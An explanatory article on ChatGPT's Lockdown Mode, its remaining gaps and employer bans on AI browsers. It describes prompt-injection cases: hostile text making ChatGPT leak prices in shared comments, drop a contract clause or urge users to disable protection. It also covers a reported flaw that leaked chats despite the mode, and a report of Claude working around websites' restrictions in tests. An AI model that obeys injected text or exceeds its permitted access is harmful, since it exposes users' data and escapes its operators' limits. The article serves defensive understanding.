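A deterministic block protects only the routes it covers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let chats leak despite Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, notes that this feature wasn't on OpenAI's published list of restrictions. Check Point demonstrated stealing messages silently in one desktop app, and nobody has reported an attack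 on real customers.

OpenAI's promise about its own network doesn't cover the user's computer, where the ChatGPT app has its own internet connection. OpenAI therefore has to check both the app and its servers, and check again whenever it adds a feature. Brinsa notes that the feature with the flaw arrived in February 2026, the same month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode.

A gap in a deterministic block is serious because anyone who knows about it can exploit it, possibly every time. But it is easier to confirm that a particular gap has been closed than that a model has learned to refuse an attack. Check Point retried its method after OpenAI's change and confirmed that it no longer worked. Retesting a model gives only an estimate of how often the attack will succeed.

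### What can still go wrong

Apps connect ChatGPT to other services, such as email or shared documents. On personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services and actions that would change something in them, where they conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* explains that connections using data already copied to OpenAI still work, because searching that copy doesn't trigger a live request, just as reading a cached web page doesn't. ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents are unavailable because they need more than copied data.

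Larger organisations have more freedom to weaken the protection. Their administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the organisation doesn't trust, or any action in a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result.

For example, an employee might let ChatGPT add comments to a document shared with a supplier. If hostile text got ChatGPT to put the company's maximum price in a comment, the supplier could read it. No web address would be involved, so neither cached browsing nor an address check would help. An employee whose administrator allowed ChatGPT to add such comments could be less protected than someone using Lockdown Mode on a free account.

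Read-only apps are safer because they don't create anything an outsider can see. But they can bring more private data into the conversation, which an attacker could steal if they find another way to send it out.

Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex has its own settings, where a developer can turn on internet access, list approved domains and restrict the types of request Codex may make. OpenAI labels Codex's internet setting "Elevated Risk", along with certain features in ChatGPT and its Atlas browser, and says it will remove each label once its safeguards are good enough.

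OpenAI also warns that data could leak through new techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Memory might be part of such a combination, because Lockdown Mode doesn't change how it works. ChatGPT might remember something from a protected chat and bring it into a later chat where the user has turned live browsing back on. Someone who switches Lockdown Mode on and off should probably turn off memory.

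Lockdown Mode also does not prevent wrong answers. If hidden text in an uploaded contract got ChatGPT to omit a penalty clause from its summary, no data would leave the chat, but the user might sign the contract without knowing about the penalty.

### One research task in both modes

Suppose an accountant uploads the accounts of a client, a small bakery, to ChatGPT. The accountant asks it to find the current rules for a government energy grant, check whether the bakery qualifies and work out the payment.

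| Step | Ordinary ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Deep Research reads many sources and writes a report | ChatGPT searches stored pages, which may be old or missing |
| Check for changes this week | ChatGPT can open the live page | The accountant has to open it |
| Use the government's spreadsheet of payment rates | ChatGPT can download it | The accountant downloads it and uploads it to the chat |
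| Fill in the online eligibility form | Agent Mode can try | The accountant fills it in |
| Compare the bakery's accounts with the rules | ChatGPT can do it | ChatGPT can still do it |

ChatGPT can still analyze material for the accountant, but the accountant has to gather more of it. Downloading one spreadsheet takes a minute, but losing Deep Research could add hours if the rules are spread over many documents. The most serious loss is probably access to current information. If the government changed the rules on Monday and the stored copy dates from Friday, ChatGPT could give a confident answer based on the old rules, so the accountant would have to check the live page before advising the client.

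In return, a hostile page has far fewer ways to get the bakery's accounts out. The benefit depends on what ChatGPT would otherwise have been doing. The ordinary address check already made reading a few government pages fairly safe. It would have been much riskier to let Agent Mode visit grant consultants' websites and type into their forms with the accounts in the same conversation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the mode a "pragmatic concession" and considers the trade-off worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT. The accountant could avoid most of the lost time by researching the grant in an ordinary chat, without mentioning the bakery, and then comparing the findings with the accounts in a second chat in Lockdown Mode. This relies on the accountant turning memory off and never uploading the accounts to the ordinary chat.

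### Why OpenAI leaves it off by default

When OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, it said the mode was for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. The help page still says that the mode is "not intended for everyone". Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as arguing that losing features is worthwhile for people who are at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

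This is a reasonable default. Someone who uses ChatGPT for train times and recipes would lose up-to-date answers every day to protect conversations that contain little worth stealing. But the people who need the setting may not think OpenAI's description applies to them. A school secretary who uploads pupils' records, for example, probably doesn't think of themselves as a target for hackers. OpenAI's wording in June was better because it also mentioned people working with sensitive information.

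Willison infers from Lockdown Mode's existence that ordinary ChatGPT doesn't robustly protect data against a determined attacker. OpenAI comes close to agreeing when it says the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. Users can decide for themselves whether to use the mode, but only if they know it exists and roughly what it does.

Lockdown Mode requires an account, so signed-out visitors can't turn it on. They usually have less data at risk because their conversations have no connected apps or saved history, though the conversations still contain anything they type or upload.

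People with personal and small business accounts can also turn the mode off for one chat, so someone who occasionally needs a live page can keep the protection in their other chats. But a hostile instruction in a stored page can still influence ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT might then advise the user to turn Lockdown Mode off to finish the task, and a user in a hurry might agree.

In a larger organisation, an administrator applies the mode by assigning employees to a Lockdown Mode role. Its restrictions override any other role that allows a restricted feature, until the workspace owner removes the employee from the Lockdown Mode role. This is sensible because an organisation may give someone several roles over time and forget about one of them.

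Help Net Security reports that turning on Developer Mode in a personal account turns Lockdown Mode off. Developer Mode is for connecting and testing outside tools.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop an intruder from using ChatGPT as a relay, because it applies only to accounts where it is turned on, and the intruder can open a separate session with live browsing. For example, malware on a laptop could use ChatGPT signed out even if the laptop's owner had Lockdown Mode on in their own account. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to restrict live browsing for people who hadn't asked it to, such as everyone without an account.

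### When an employer removes the feature

Organisations can also remove web access for everyone doing a certain kind of work. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions.

The research firm Gartner gave employers similar advice about AI browsers in December 2025. Analysts including Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote its report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, according to Information Security Buzz. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm's advice that security chiefs should block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future".

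Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons. Some involve an attacker, such as prompt injection or a fake site that gets the browser to give away a password. Even without an attacker, an assistant might misunderstand a request and buy the wrong thing at the company's expense, or an employee might tell it to complete their cyber security training for them. Better defences against hostile pages wouldn't prevent either problem.

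A few weeks later, the University of Washington's tests of AI browsers showed that Gartner had good reason to be cautious. Anthropic's results from July 2026 are much more encouraging, but they cover only one company's models and safeguards. An employer that followed Gartner's advice a year ago should look again at the evidence for each product.

Other security specialists objected to the advice. According to the news site AllMind, they called blanket bans unsustainable and recommended that companies assess the AI service behind each browser, write procedures for its use and introduce it gradually under supervision. Gartner's position was more qualified than its title, since it expected only organisations with a low tolerance for risk to need long-term blocks.

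A ban on AI browsers still lets staff use an ordinary assistant that reads public pages from its provider's servers, without access to their logged-in accounts. But the ban has become harder to apply now that Chrome and Edge have assistants too. Employers have to control AI features in the browsers staff already use, as well as forbid a few unfamiliar programs.

The employer also has to consider what staff will do instead. Someone who has been using an AI browser to collect prices from 30 suppliers may not go back to doing it by hand. They might install an unapproved extension, or forward the supplier list to a personal account and do the work on their own laptop. The company could have supervised the browser it blocked, but it might not know about the replacement, and it would have no endpoint records of what the assistant did and no contract with its provider.

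Some bans are still justified. A hospital, for example, has good reason to keep AI browsers away from patient records, even if some staff find that inconvenient. But a ban is more likely to hold if the employer also offers another way to do most of the same tasks. For checking supplier prices, that might be an AI browser in a separate profile that isn't logged in to anything. It could visit all 30 public websites, and if a hostile page misled it, it would have no open company accounts to act on.
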